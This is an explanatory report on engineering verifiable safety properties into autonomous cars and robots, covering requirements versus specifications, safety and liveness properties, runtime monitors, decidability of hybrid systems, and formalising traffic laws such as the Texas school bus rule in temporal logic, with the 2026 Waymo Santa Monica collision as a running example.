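# Building verifiable safety properties into autonomous vehicles and robots

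## What it means to build a property into an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that receives a goal from people and decides for itself how to reach it. Examples include driverless taxis, drones that inspect mines, and household robots that fetch and carry objects. Designers cannot list every situation the machine will meet and specify the right response to each, but they may still want to promise, for instance, that it never drives into a person. A property is built in if it follows from the machine's design under assumptions that the designers state. This gives stronger assurance than observing the property in tests of a finished machine, because the next situation may differ from all those tested.

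This report takes its definition of autonomy from *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), the consensus view of a working group of robotics engineers. An autonomous machine, as opposed to an automated one, makes its own decisions in surroundings too complex to predict, regardless of how intelligent it is. A robot arm in an assembly plant may work all day without help and may run clever software, but Leahy and colleagues call it automated because the factory strictly controls what it can encounter, so engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. If the same arm worked in a family kitchen, around children and pets, engineers could no longer make that prediction. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, base the distinction on how a system reaches its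 decisions. Programmers may code an automatic system's decisions in advance, while a fully autonomous system chooses based on its own goals and a changing context.

Operators restore some of the factory's order by keeping the machine within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which engineers designed it. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) that many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within these limits, and they consider this often a deliberate and sound choice. A fence around a solar farm keeps most strangers away from a maintenance robot, but autonomous taxis restricted to familiar streets will still encounter children.

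### One braking decision

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph past a line of stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the cars and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and the robotaxi slowed to under 6 mph before contact.

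Engineers usually divide what happens between a car detecting a child and slowing down into perception, planning, control and actuation. Perception turns raw sensor signals into a description of the scene. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that in Waymo cars, lidar (a laser scanner) supplies the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras supply meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light, and radar tracks velocity and works through rain and fog. Software combines the three into a list of objects, such as a person or an SUV.

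Planning then predicts how those objects will move and picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. In the case of the girl in Santa Monica, the new trajectory was a hard stop. Control converts the trajectory into commands, such as how much braking force to apply, and corrects them many times a second. Actuation is the physical response, in which the brake pads grip and the tyres hold the road or slide.

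Waymo uses neural networks for much of its perception and planning. These are learned components, meaning that their behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, notes that such components suit tasks that are hard to describe in logic, like recognising a pedestrian, but that their decisions are much harder to inspect than those of explicit rules.

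Some developers now replace this chain with a single "end-to-end" network that takes in camera images and puts out steering commands, a trend that a Waymo vice president criticised in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has an interest in making this criticism because it competes with those developers, but the criticism has a technical basis. If a network has no intermediate result that represents pedestrians, it is hard to write a rule about pedestrians for anything inside the network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes networks that are also trained as a whole but still produce an explicit list of objects, which other software can use to check a planned trajectory.

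### From a wish to a specification

A requirement states in ordinary language what the machine must do or must never do, such as "the car must not hit a person who steps into the road". A specification is a requirement written so precisely that any given behaviour either satisfies it or does not. Leahy and colleagues use the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" to show how much work it takes to turn a requirement into a specification. "See" concerns sensor signals, "stop" is a decision, and stopping ten feet away depends on brakes and tyres. Engineers describe each of these in a different technical vocabulary, and a proof about one does not automatically apply to another.

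The British software engineer Michael Jackson gave the classic account of how the pieces fit together. A requirement, argues Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, is always about the world outside the computer, while the computer touches that world only through its sensors and its commands. A specification for the software may therefore mention nothing else. Facts about the environment have to bridge the gap:

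E, S ⊢ R

Here E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S, without any further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift that must stop level with a floor. The specification requires the software to switch the motor off when the floor sensor comes on. Stopping level also depends on the equipment. On the way up, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If wear lets the car drift 10 inches instead, it stops 1.75 inches too high and somebody trips, even though the software has met its specification.

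For the robotaxi, S might require full braking within a tenth of a second whenever the object list contains a person in the car's path. E would include the grip of the road, the strength of the brakes and the claim that a person in view always appears in the list. But no software could make R true in every case, because if a child appears closer than the car's stopping distance, the car will hit the child however well it brakes. Jackson asks engineers to check early whether any machine could satisfy a requirement in the given environment. None could satisfy this one, so someone has to rewrite it, perhaps as a duty to drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who might step out from between parked cars.

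The difference was small in Santa Monica. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v₀ to speed v₁ covers a distance of (v₀² − v₁²)/2b. Waymo gave these speeds as 17 and 6 mph, so a car braking at the same rate over the same distance would have stopped from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph.

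Whether the car behaved well depends on the requirement it is judged against. Waymo compares its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver, who it calculates would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. This comparison is evidence that the car braked quickly, but it doesn't establish whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there in the first place. When NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened its inquiry, it noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby that morning.

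Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification shows that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a specification. Validation checks that the specification captures what people need. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's version of the two questions, "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) divides each task in two. To verify a system, engineers must show that the program satisfies the specification, and that the specification ensures the requirement is met if the stated facts about the environment are true. To validate it, they must ask whether they found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the environment. Easterbrook's example is a password system that works in an office but fails, unchanged, in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords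 share them.

### Testing afterwards, or designing for the property

Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations and watching what it does. It is one method of verification and often the only practical one, but for autonomous machines it can take a very long time. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A developer who wanted 95 percent confidence in that figure from road data alone would need about three million hours without an accident, and the public would share the road with an unverified car during that time.

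Farrell and colleagues describe how engineers verified a robot that had already been built, an arm meant to grasp pieces of space debris. The engineers modelled its hardware and software and wrote 20 requirements, covering things like collisions, the point of contact and the force of the grip. They proved what they could about the software and added monitors to check the rest while the robot ran. The monitors caught faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. But the design was already fixed by the time some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

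The other approach starts with the property and chooses an architecture that ensures it. Luckcuck recommends using learned components only for the jobs that need them and designing the rest of the system so that their mistakes cannot spread. Another case that Farrell and colleagues collect is a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Its proposed design includes a safety system that is physically separate from the control system and independent of it. In principle, engineers could then prove a limit on the robot's movements by examining the safety system, while leaving the control software free to change. Some methods go further and use an algorithm to generate the decision-making component from the specification, so that it is correct by construction.

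An architecture of this kind can guarantee only what its parts support. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, which the company calls a "hard backstop". Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, so its presence does not prove that it stops every dangerous trajectory. Engineers also still have to test a system designed for a particular property, for example by measuring how its brakes perform.

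### The claim as an argument

When a developer says "this machine has property P by design", the claim rests on six premises:

1. P is of a checkable kind: any given behaviour of the machine either satisfies it or does not.
2. P is what people need from the machine.
3. In a model of the machine and its surroundings, the design entails P under stated assumptions A.
4. The software that runs on the machine matches the model.
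5. A holds while the machine operates, including what A assumes about the sensors' reports.
6. All this survives updates, and the developer can show it to an outsider.

Jackson's formula is at the centre of the list, with A replacing his E. Each premise can fail while the other five hold.

A property cannot be proved if there is no fixed answer to whether a robot complies with it. Farrell and colleagues mention the instruction to "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". Two honest observers could watch the same recording of a robot in a corridor and disagree about whether it complied. A property can also be checkable but wrong. A care robot that never moves satisfies "never bump into a person" but cannot help someone who has fallen.

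It is easy to make errors when reasoning from a design to a property. A stopping-distance proof that leaves out the delay between detection and braking underestimates the distance by two and a half feet for every tenth of a second of delay at 17 mph. Even when the design is sound, the software may depart from it because of ordinary programming mistakes. Jackson attributes the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to such mistakes.

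Designers have less control over the assumptions than over the other premises, because the assumptions concern the world. Brakes wear, ice forms and road layouts change after they have been mapped. A program that monitors the machine as it runs can detect some of these changes. But as Leahy and colleagues point out, a monitor that detects weakened brakes cannot by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether, so someone must also specify and verify the response. Perception failures are harder for the system itself to detect. For example, a car may brake exactly as specified for every pedestrian on its object list and still hit one missing from the list.

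Developers have to re-examine the whole safety argument each time they update a system's software. Waymo says it continuously flags poor driving, retrains its networks, tests the result in simulation and sends the new version to the fleet. Each new version is, strictly, a different machine from the one the earlier evidence covered, which is why Mousavi and colleagues want every component to be verified throughout its evolution. Outsiders may also doubt that an update fixed the problem it was meant to fix. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that in November 2026 the regulator was examining whether a software recall Waymo had carried out the year before had worked. To answer such a question, a developer needs a safety case as well as a good design. A safety case is a record that connects the design, the evidence and the version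 now on the road.

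## What makes a property verifiable

A developer who claims that a machine has property P by design first needs a P that somebody can check. In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists worked out what this involves, mostly for ordinary programs. They start with a complete record of what a system does, called a behaviour. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states s₀s₁s₂…, where s₀ is the state at the start and s₁ is the state one step later. A machine that switches off repeats its last state for ever. For a delivery robot, each state might include its position, its speed, whether its lid is open and where people are standing.

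*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of sequences of states. For example, the property "the lid stays shut while the robot moves" is the set of all sequences in which no state has the lid open and the robot's speed above zero. A robot has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property forbids some bad event. Under Alpern and Schneider's exact definition, any behaviour that violates the property does so by some finite point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if, for every behaviour σ outside P, there is a number i such that every behaviour starting with the first i states of σ is also outside P. For example, if a robot must never move with its lid open, shutting the lid after it has done so does not undo the violation.

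A liveness property requires some good event but sets no deadline for it. Every finite sequence has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. For example, "the robot eventually returns to its charging dock" is a liveness property. A robot that has wandered for a week may still return tomorrow, so no finite recording can show a violation.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Keep the lid locked until you reach the customer, and do reach the customer" has a safety part about the lid and a liveness part about arriving. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits in this way. For any property P, let S be the set of behaviours that never reach a point after which no continuation satisfies P. S is a safety property because every behaviour outside S reaches such a point after finitely many steps. Let L contain every behaviour in P and every behaviour outside S.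 Every behaviour in P belongs to both S and L, and any behaviour that belongs to both must be in P, so P is exactly the overlap of S and L.

The last step is to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation of a beginning satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

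The split matters to engineers because safety and liveness properties need different proofs. For a safety property, they look for an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the bad event. For a liveness property, they look for a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of doors between the robot and its dock. A liveness proof of this kind easily fails in a building full of people, because a crowd in the corridor can keep the number from falling.

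A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If a robot must return within ten minutes, a ten-minute recording can show a violation. The deadline also makes the requirement stricter, so a robot that returns a minute late because it let a hospital trolley pass has violated it.

### What a monitor can enforce

Designers can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks a specification while the machine operates, instead of proving a property in advance. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) considered monitors that watch each step of a system and can intervene only by halting it before a step that would violate the specification. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

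The proof rests on the limits of this kind of monitor. It has no information about future steps, so it must halt a system whose behaviour so far breaks the rule, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. It must also do so after a finite number of steps. And it observes only the current run, so it cannot enforce rules that compare different runs. Schneider's example is a rule against leaking information. Whether a home robot's movements reveal that its owner is away depends on how the robot would have moved with the owner at home, which the monitor cannot observe.

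Schneider describes the monitor as a small state machine that runs alongside the system. One example has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor halts any program that tries to send one after reading a file. The same design would suit a robot arm that must not move after somebody opens its cage. Engineers can break a long list of rules into small pieces and enforce them all by running several monitors together. But Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule holds only if the designers have found them all.

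Not every safety property can be enforced by halting the program. For example, a rule might forbid waiting for a shared resource longer than a set number of seconds. A violation can be detected in finite time, but halting the program does not prevent it because the clock keeps running. Halting does work if the limit is a number of program steps.

Momentum causes the same difficulty on the road. Stopping a car's software at 60 mph does not stop the car, so a monitor that intervenes just before a collision is too late. Designers therefore need a monitor that can brake and that enforces a stricter rule, such as "always have room to stop". Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one but may forbid harmless behaviour as well; the strictest possible rule forbids all behaviour.

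### Why no algorithm settles every case

To prove that a car always has room to stop, or to program a monitor for it, engineers must work out which states the car can reach. If a program has finitely many states, a computer can in principle check them all. But cars and robots are hybrid systems, in which software switches between discrete modes such as cruising and braking while position, speed and battery charge change continuously. Checking a safety property of a hybrid system means determining whether the system can get from a permitted starting state to a forbidden one, which is called a reachability problem.

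In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) tried to establish which models have an algorithm that can always answer this question and which don't. They used models with very simple physics, in which each quantity changes at a rate between two limits that are fixed for each mode. The water in a tank, for example, rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a second with the valve in one position and falls by 2 to 4 in the other. They found an algorithm that always gives the right answer if the model never compares two quantities with different rate limits and assigns a quantity a new value whenever its rate limits change.

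If either of these conditions fails, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model. This is true even for models whose only continuous quantities are clocks and a single stopwatch, which can pause and later resume from the same reading.

The proof uses a simple computer with two counters that can only add one to a counter, subtract one or test for zero. Given enough time, such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever halt. Henzinger and colleagues showed how to construct a hybrid model that imitates any given machine and reaches a marked state if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Reachability analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Mitra, points out that this rules out fully automatic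 verification of safety properties for the whole class of models.

Real machines routinely violate the second condition. A car's speed does not jump to a new value when the brakes come on, and a robot's battery keeps its charge when the robot switches modes. But the theorem is about methods that work for every model in a class, so engineers may still be able to prove that a particular design is safe.

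Designers have two main ways around the problem. They can restrict the dynamics, building the machine or its model to fit a class that an algorithm can handle. Or they can over-approximate by computing a larger set of states that includes every reachable one. If the larger set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe.

Suppose the tank starts with 50 centimetres of water and fills for ten seconds. If the level rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a second, it ends up between 60 and 80. If the rim is at 90, the tank cannot overflow, however the rate varies within that range. If the rim is at 75, the calculation shows a possible overflow, even though a pump running steadily at 2 centimetres a second would raise the level only to 70. Over-approximation catches every danger in the model, but it can also flag a safe design as unsafe, which in a car may mean needless braking. It gives no protection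 if the true rate is outside the modelled range, such as 5 centimetres a second.

An algorithm that always finishes may still take too long. The reachability problem that Henzinger and colleagues solved belongs to a class in which, for the hardest problems, the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the model.

### Four tests for a requirement

These results suggest four tests for whether a requirement is verifiable:

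1. It refers only to quantities that the system can observe.
2. Any violation shows within a finite time.
3. Meeting it does not depend on what other people do, unless something limits what they can do.
4. Engineers have a method that settles it at the system's real size.

The test about other people is needed because an invariant must hold after every step, including the steps that others take. If a pedestrian in the model can do anything at any speed, the pedestrian can break almost any invariant about distance.

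The table applies the tests to five requirements as people might first write them. Three of them are adapted from Leahy and colleagues.

| Requirement | Observable? | Violation shows in finite time? | Independent of others' conduct? | Method at real size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian | Only for pedestrians the system detects | Yes | No | Yes, once the wording is exact |
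| Never collide | Yes | Yes | No | Only with limits on other road users |
| Fewer than one accident per million hours | Not within a single drive | No | No | Statistics only |
| Drive reasonably | No | No | No | No |
| Always obey a stop command | Yes for a button, doubtful for a shout | Only with a deadline | Yes | Yes for a button |

The pedestrian rule needs the least work. Engineers can check it only for people on the car's object list, and the car cannot keep ten feet away from somebody who walks up to it. A verifiable version covers only listed pedestrians who are heading into the car's path at no more than a stated speed. The car must start braking while the gap is larger than the sum of ten feet, its stopping distance, and the distance the pedestrian covers before the car stops. That sum is about 36 feet for a car at 17 mph that reacts in a tenth of a second and slows by 20 feet per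 second every second, with a pedestrian walking towards it at 6 feet per second. The rewritten rule does not cover people whom the system fails to detect, people who run, or people who first appear at closer range, as the girl in Santa Monica did.

"Never collide" is a common example of a safety property, but a car cannot guarantee it, because another driver can hit the car even when it is parked. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that many test methods ignore this. They create situations in which the car cannot brake hard enough to avoid a crash, such as another vehicle suddenly cutting in, and then count the crash as the car's failure. For the car to be able to pass, the requirement has to become "never collide as long as other road users stay within these limits", followed by figures for their speed and braking. For a warehouse robot, it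 might become "be standing still before anybody touches you", with a limit on how fast people walk. The revised requirement no longer protects against people who exceed the limits, such as drunk drivers.

The accident rate is a property of many drives, so no single drive can settle it. Even two accidents in the first hour could be followed by ten million hours without one. Leahy and colleagues describe how engineers of conventional systems work out how reliable each sensor, actuator and controller must be for the whole system to meet a target rate. To keep accidents below one per million hours, for example, they might allow fewer than one per two million hours from missed objects, and fewer than one per four million each from planning and from brakes. Engineers can then test each part separately. The evidence for each figure is still statistical, though, and the breakdown leaves out any accident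 in which every part meets its own target but the combination fails. Leahy and colleagues regard checking that such a breakdown is correct and complete as a research problem in its own right.

"Drive reasonably" fails all four tests because it doesn't specify anything to measure. Designers can replace it with a list of rules, many of them from traffic law, and some of those will pass. The list will never be complete, because somebody has to think of a situation before writing a rule for it. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, imagine a small delivery vehicle in a factory yard that should avoid splashing people when it crosses a puddle or startling them by silently appearing beside them. Rules for both situations are easy to write once somebody has thought of them.

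Without a deadline, the stop command is a liveness property, since a robot that is still moving might obey later. "Stand still within two seconds of a press on this button" is a safety property, and a monitor with control of the brakes can enforce it. Because braking takes time, the designers must also limit the robot's speed. A robot that slows by 1 metre per second every second has to travel at less than 2 metres per second. The rewritten version passes all four tests but does not cover commands that come from anywhere other than the button. Harel and colleagues ask what a valet-parking robot would do if somebody chased it, yelling at it to stop, and how a worker who has just dropped a contact lens could halt a vehicle that cannot see the lens. The word "always" is also a problem, because stopping can be dangerous, for instance on a level crossing, and each exception needs its own specification.

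### Can anyone specify driving?

*System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) considers 28 skills that the California PATH research project expected of self-driving cars, including following a car in stop-and-go traffic, making "appropriate right-of-way decisions" and responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. To verify any one of them, engineers would have to break it down into exact statements about physical quantities, software events and the geometry of the scene. Joseph Sifakis thought this problem looked insurmountable, though he had helped create the field of automatic verification and shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on a technique called model checking.

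He had two further reasons for doubt. Learned components have no written requirements to verify them against, since nobody specifies how a dog looks different from a cat. The development methods that standards require for critical systems were also affordable only up to some hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and researchers had not found an automatic way to infer a large system's properties from those of its parts at reasonable cost. He concluded that designers should stop trying to guarantee trustworthiness in advance and rely more on controllers that detect trouble during operation and steer the system away from harm.

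Harel and colleagues add that people often do not know what they want from the machine. Someone who wants a robot to clean a floor could specify the actions, the kinds of dirt or how the floor should look afterwards, but would still have to say whether the robot may unplug a device in its way. Goals also conflict. The owner of a chemical plant may want a delivery vehicle with an urgent load to drive carefully past a stop sign without stopping, while the manufacturer wants the vehicle to always stop, to limit the company's liability. Harel and colleagues doubt that anyone can prescribe the right choice for every such case in advance. Some requirements emerge only when people watch the machine at work, as when a vehicle repeats its path so precisely that it wears out the floor.

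Sifakis later helped to write one of the more detailed replies to his own objection. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, sort the situations a car meets into three types: a road with no junction in view, a merge into a lane where others have priority, and a crossing. At a merge or a crossing the car first approaches slowly enough to stop before the point of conflict, and goes ahead only once it has calculated that the way will stay clear. In all three situations it preserves the invariant

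p + B(v) ≤ π

where p is the car's position along its route, B(v) is the distance it needs to brake from speed v, and π is the end of the space that the traffic rules currently leave free for it. Bozga and Sifakis prove that if all vehicles start in a safe state and follow these policies, none of them ever collides or breaks a speed limit. The proof holds for any number of cars, because each car has to consider only the vehicle in front and those whose routes cross its own.

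This shows that "never collide" can be broken down into checkable pieces, at least for well-behaved traffic. Bozga and Sifakis assume that a separate perception system has produced an accurate map of everything nearby, and that all drivers obey the rules. The only obstacles in their model are vehicles and signals, so it leaves out pedestrians and police officers directing traffic. Car following, merging and crossing junctions, all on the PATH list, fit the model well, but responding to citizens after a crash does not fit at all. Bozga and Sifakis left U-turns, parking and trials in simulation for later work.

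Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic about the missing requirements. In *Assured Autonomy*, which draws on a series of workshops with industry, government and universities, they agree that the lack of unambiguous requirements is a major bottleneck for verification, but they think researchers could settle on shared requirements much as machine learning researchers share datasets. Their proposal would help more with merging than with deciding whether a vehicle may pass a stop sign.

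The objection is also weaker when the claim is modest. A developer who promises that a robot will stop within two seconds of a button press does not have to formalise the rest of its behaviour. The method Sifakis recommends allows for this, because designers record which properties they have guaranteed in advance and which they leave to monitoring.

Testing runs into the same difficulty, because engineers can generalise from the situations they have tried to others only if the autopilot has two kinds of consistency, which Li and colleagues call rationality and determinacy. A rational autopilot that passes a hard test also passes easier ones of the same kind. Without rationality, an autopilot might merge safely into a short gap in traffic and then crash while merging into a longer one. A determinate autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from some starting point can also complete it from every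 point along the way. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most lacked these properties. The results do not cover the proprietary software in commercial robotaxis, but Li and colleagues concluded that nobody could obtain strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of autopilots with the methods available in 2025. They recommend that developers design for rationality and determinacy from the start, so that test results can support conclusions about untested situations.

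## Writing the requirement: traffic law and reasonable conduct

A property that engineers can verify is of little use if it isn't what people need from the machine. For cars, traffic law is an obvious source of requirements, since legislators have already debated it and drivers already have to follow it. But legislators write for human readers, and often loosely. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues attribute this partly to courts' need to decide cases on little evidence. An autonomous car records the scene around it, so investigators could judge its conduct by much more exact rules if someone wrote them.

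### A language for rules about time

Many traffic rules concern the order of events, such as stopping at a line and then waiting for a light. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⇒). Suppose p and q are statements that are either true or false in each state of a behaviour. The three main operators are:

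- □p, "always p": p is true now and in every later state.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or in some later state.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or in some later state, and p is true in every state before that.

For a delivery robot, □¬(lid open ∧ moving) is a safety property and ◇(at the dock) is a liveness property. The formula (lid locked) U (at the customer) combines both, because it requires the robot to keep the lid locked on the way and to arrive.

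Legal duties often require a weaker "until", because the awaited event may never happen. For example, a driver may not proceed until the light turns green, but it might never turn green. Engineers write this as p W q, short for (p U q) ∨ □p, which means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) puts German rules for dual carriageways into one standard form, □(premise ⇒ conclusion). The premise describes when the rule applies and the conclusion describes the legal behaviour. Each exception goes into the premise with a "not" in front of it. For example, "keep as far to the right as possible" applies only if traffic is not dense and the car is not on a multi-lane road in a town.

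The form is simple, but its terms still need definitions. German drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher speed" than the other vehicle. Esterle and colleagues found court rulings that set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and they used the same figure for cars. They found no figure that defines "dense" traffic.

### The school bus rule in full

The rule that drivers must stop for a school bus, which was at issue in Waymo's recall, looks like a good candidate for an exact specification. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped on the highway to pick up or drop off a student, if the bus is operating its visual signal. They may not proceed until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals them to go, or the visual signal is off.

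The Texas Department of Public Safety describes a school bus's visual signal as either flashing red lights or a stop sign (*DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety*, 2018). Texas law exempts drivers on a separate roadway from the bus and some drivers on controlled-access highways (Public.Law, *Passing a School Bus; Offense*).

To formalise the rule, an engineer first defines predicates, which are statements that are true or false in each state:

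| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| approaching | the car is heading towards the bus on the same highway and has not reached it |
| boarding | the bus is standing on the highway to receive or discharge a student |
| signal | the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out |
| exempt | the car is on a separate roadway, or the controlled-access exception applies |
| reached | the front of the car is level with the nearer end of the bus |
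| still | the car's speed is zero |
| departing | the bus is moving again |
| waved | the bus driver has signalled the car to go on during this stop |

Two abbreviations keep the formula short:

duty = approaching ∧ boarding ∧ signal ∧ ¬exempt

release = departing ∨ waved ∨ ¬signal

The rule then consists of two formulas, both of which the car must satisfy:

□(duty ⇒ (¬reached W release))

□((duty ∧ still) ⇒ (still W release))

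Under the upper formula, a car with a duty to stop does not reach the bus before something releases the car from that duty. Under the lower one, a car that has stopped stays where it is until then. Both are safety properties because W does not require the bus ever to leave.

Small choices in the definitions matter. If "waved" were true only during the gesture, the duty would return as soon as the bus driver lowered their hand, and the car would have to stop again. The flashing lights cause a similar problem because they are dark for part of every second, so software that looks at a single camera image might conclude that the signal is off. Engineers can require the lights to stay dark for, say, two seconds before the signal counts as off. They can write this requirement in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators of temporal logic.

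Other gaps come from the law itself. The formulas allow a car to creep towards the bus for as long as the children are boarding, provided it never reaches the bus. Texas drivers "shall stop", but the statute sets no distance or time by which they must do so, and an engineer would have to choose one. The statute also does not specify whether "proceed" includes turning round and driving away.

Whether a road counts as divided depends on the state and the year. In Texas, a left-turn lane alone does not separate two roadways, according to Texas DPS's *DPS Reminds Drivers of Traffic Dangers Associated with New School Year*. Georgia's legislature changed the law in 2018 so that oncoming drivers no longer had to stop for a school bus if a turn lane divided the road, as the Georgia Attorney General's *Unofficial Opinion U2018-2* (2018) concluded. In February 2019 the legislature limited the exemption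 to roads with a grass median, an unpaved area or a physical barrier, and the change took effect the day it was signed. The formula stayed the same, but a car still using the old definition of "exempt" would have begun to break the law that day.

A car may also learn of the duty too late. If the bus's lights come on when the car is 30 feet away and travelling at 30 mph, it cannot stop in time, and the Texas provision that creates the duty makes no allowance for this. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) offers a model in its rule for yellow traffic lights, which requires a car to stop only if it can do so without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, stopping at that rate takes about 74 feet. For the bus, the distance should be measured from where the car was when the lights came on, not where it was when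 it detected them, because otherwise a car with worse perception would have an easier rule to satisfy.

Finally, an officer may wave traffic past the bus. None of the three ways to end the duty involves one, but the Texas rule on passing stationary emergency vehicles applies "unless otherwise directed by a police officer" (reproduced in Texas DPS's *Texas Transportation Code Sec. 545.157*). If another part of the code requires drivers to obey the police, engineers have to find it, define a predicate for the officer's gesture and decide which instruction prevails.

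### Checking the rules against human drivers

Researchers can test a formalised rule by running it on recordings of ordinary traffic. If most drivers appear to break it, either they disregard the law or the formalised rule is stricter than the law.

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has formalized traffic rules for German motorways. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues took the rules from German law, an international road traffic convention and court decisions. They rewrote each rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it, then translated it into metric temporal logic. They published nine rules in this form and tested eight on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

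Only 37 percent of the vehicles obeyed all eight rules, even though each recording lasted only several seconds. About 63 percent kept a safe distance from the vehicles ahead, and 78 percent kept to the speed limit. 95 percent never braked abruptly without a reason, and over 99 percent avoided illegal overtaking on the right. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and making room for emergency vehicles, but this is weak evidence for those three formulas because the situations they cover never arose.

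The safe-distance formula is unlikely to be too strict, because Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, much shorter than a person's, and a slower reaction would require a larger gap. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) describes a similar pattern in Waymo's public dataset, where drivers often broke both the distance rule and the speed limit.

The formula itself is more open to question at junctions. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff formalised five rules and tested them on recordings of two German intersections and on simulated traffic. About 90 percent of the recorded vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most never passed a stop sign, so the rate among drivers who faced one must be lower. Many violators rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just beyond it. The test also required cars to stand still for three seconds, a value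 the researchers set themselves. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police signals, so their rules cover only part of what a driver must handle at a junction.

These results make it harder to say what people want from an autonomous car. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* recommends that cars learn from human conduct as well as the written rules, so they can drive more flexibly. But people who tailgate may not want robotaxis to tailgate them. Maierhofer and colleagues also argue that autonomous cars can obey the rules strictly without holding up traffic, because they react faster than human drivers and can follow more closely while still obeying the distance rule.

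An autonomous car's assumptions need to account for how human drivers behave. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff note that predictions of where other vehicles will go rely largely on those vehicles obeying the law. When a driver breaks a rule, the prediction fails, along with any guarantee that depended on it. Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore trained neural networks to predict rule violations.

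### Translation by language models

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) reports that experts take a long time to write such formulas by hand, and that large language models have become the most common tool for translating ordinary language into temporal logic. Legal text is hard for these models to translate. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested one model on 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model translated each rule into Prolog, a logic programming language, and human experts judged whether the code would run and whether it meant the same as the rule.

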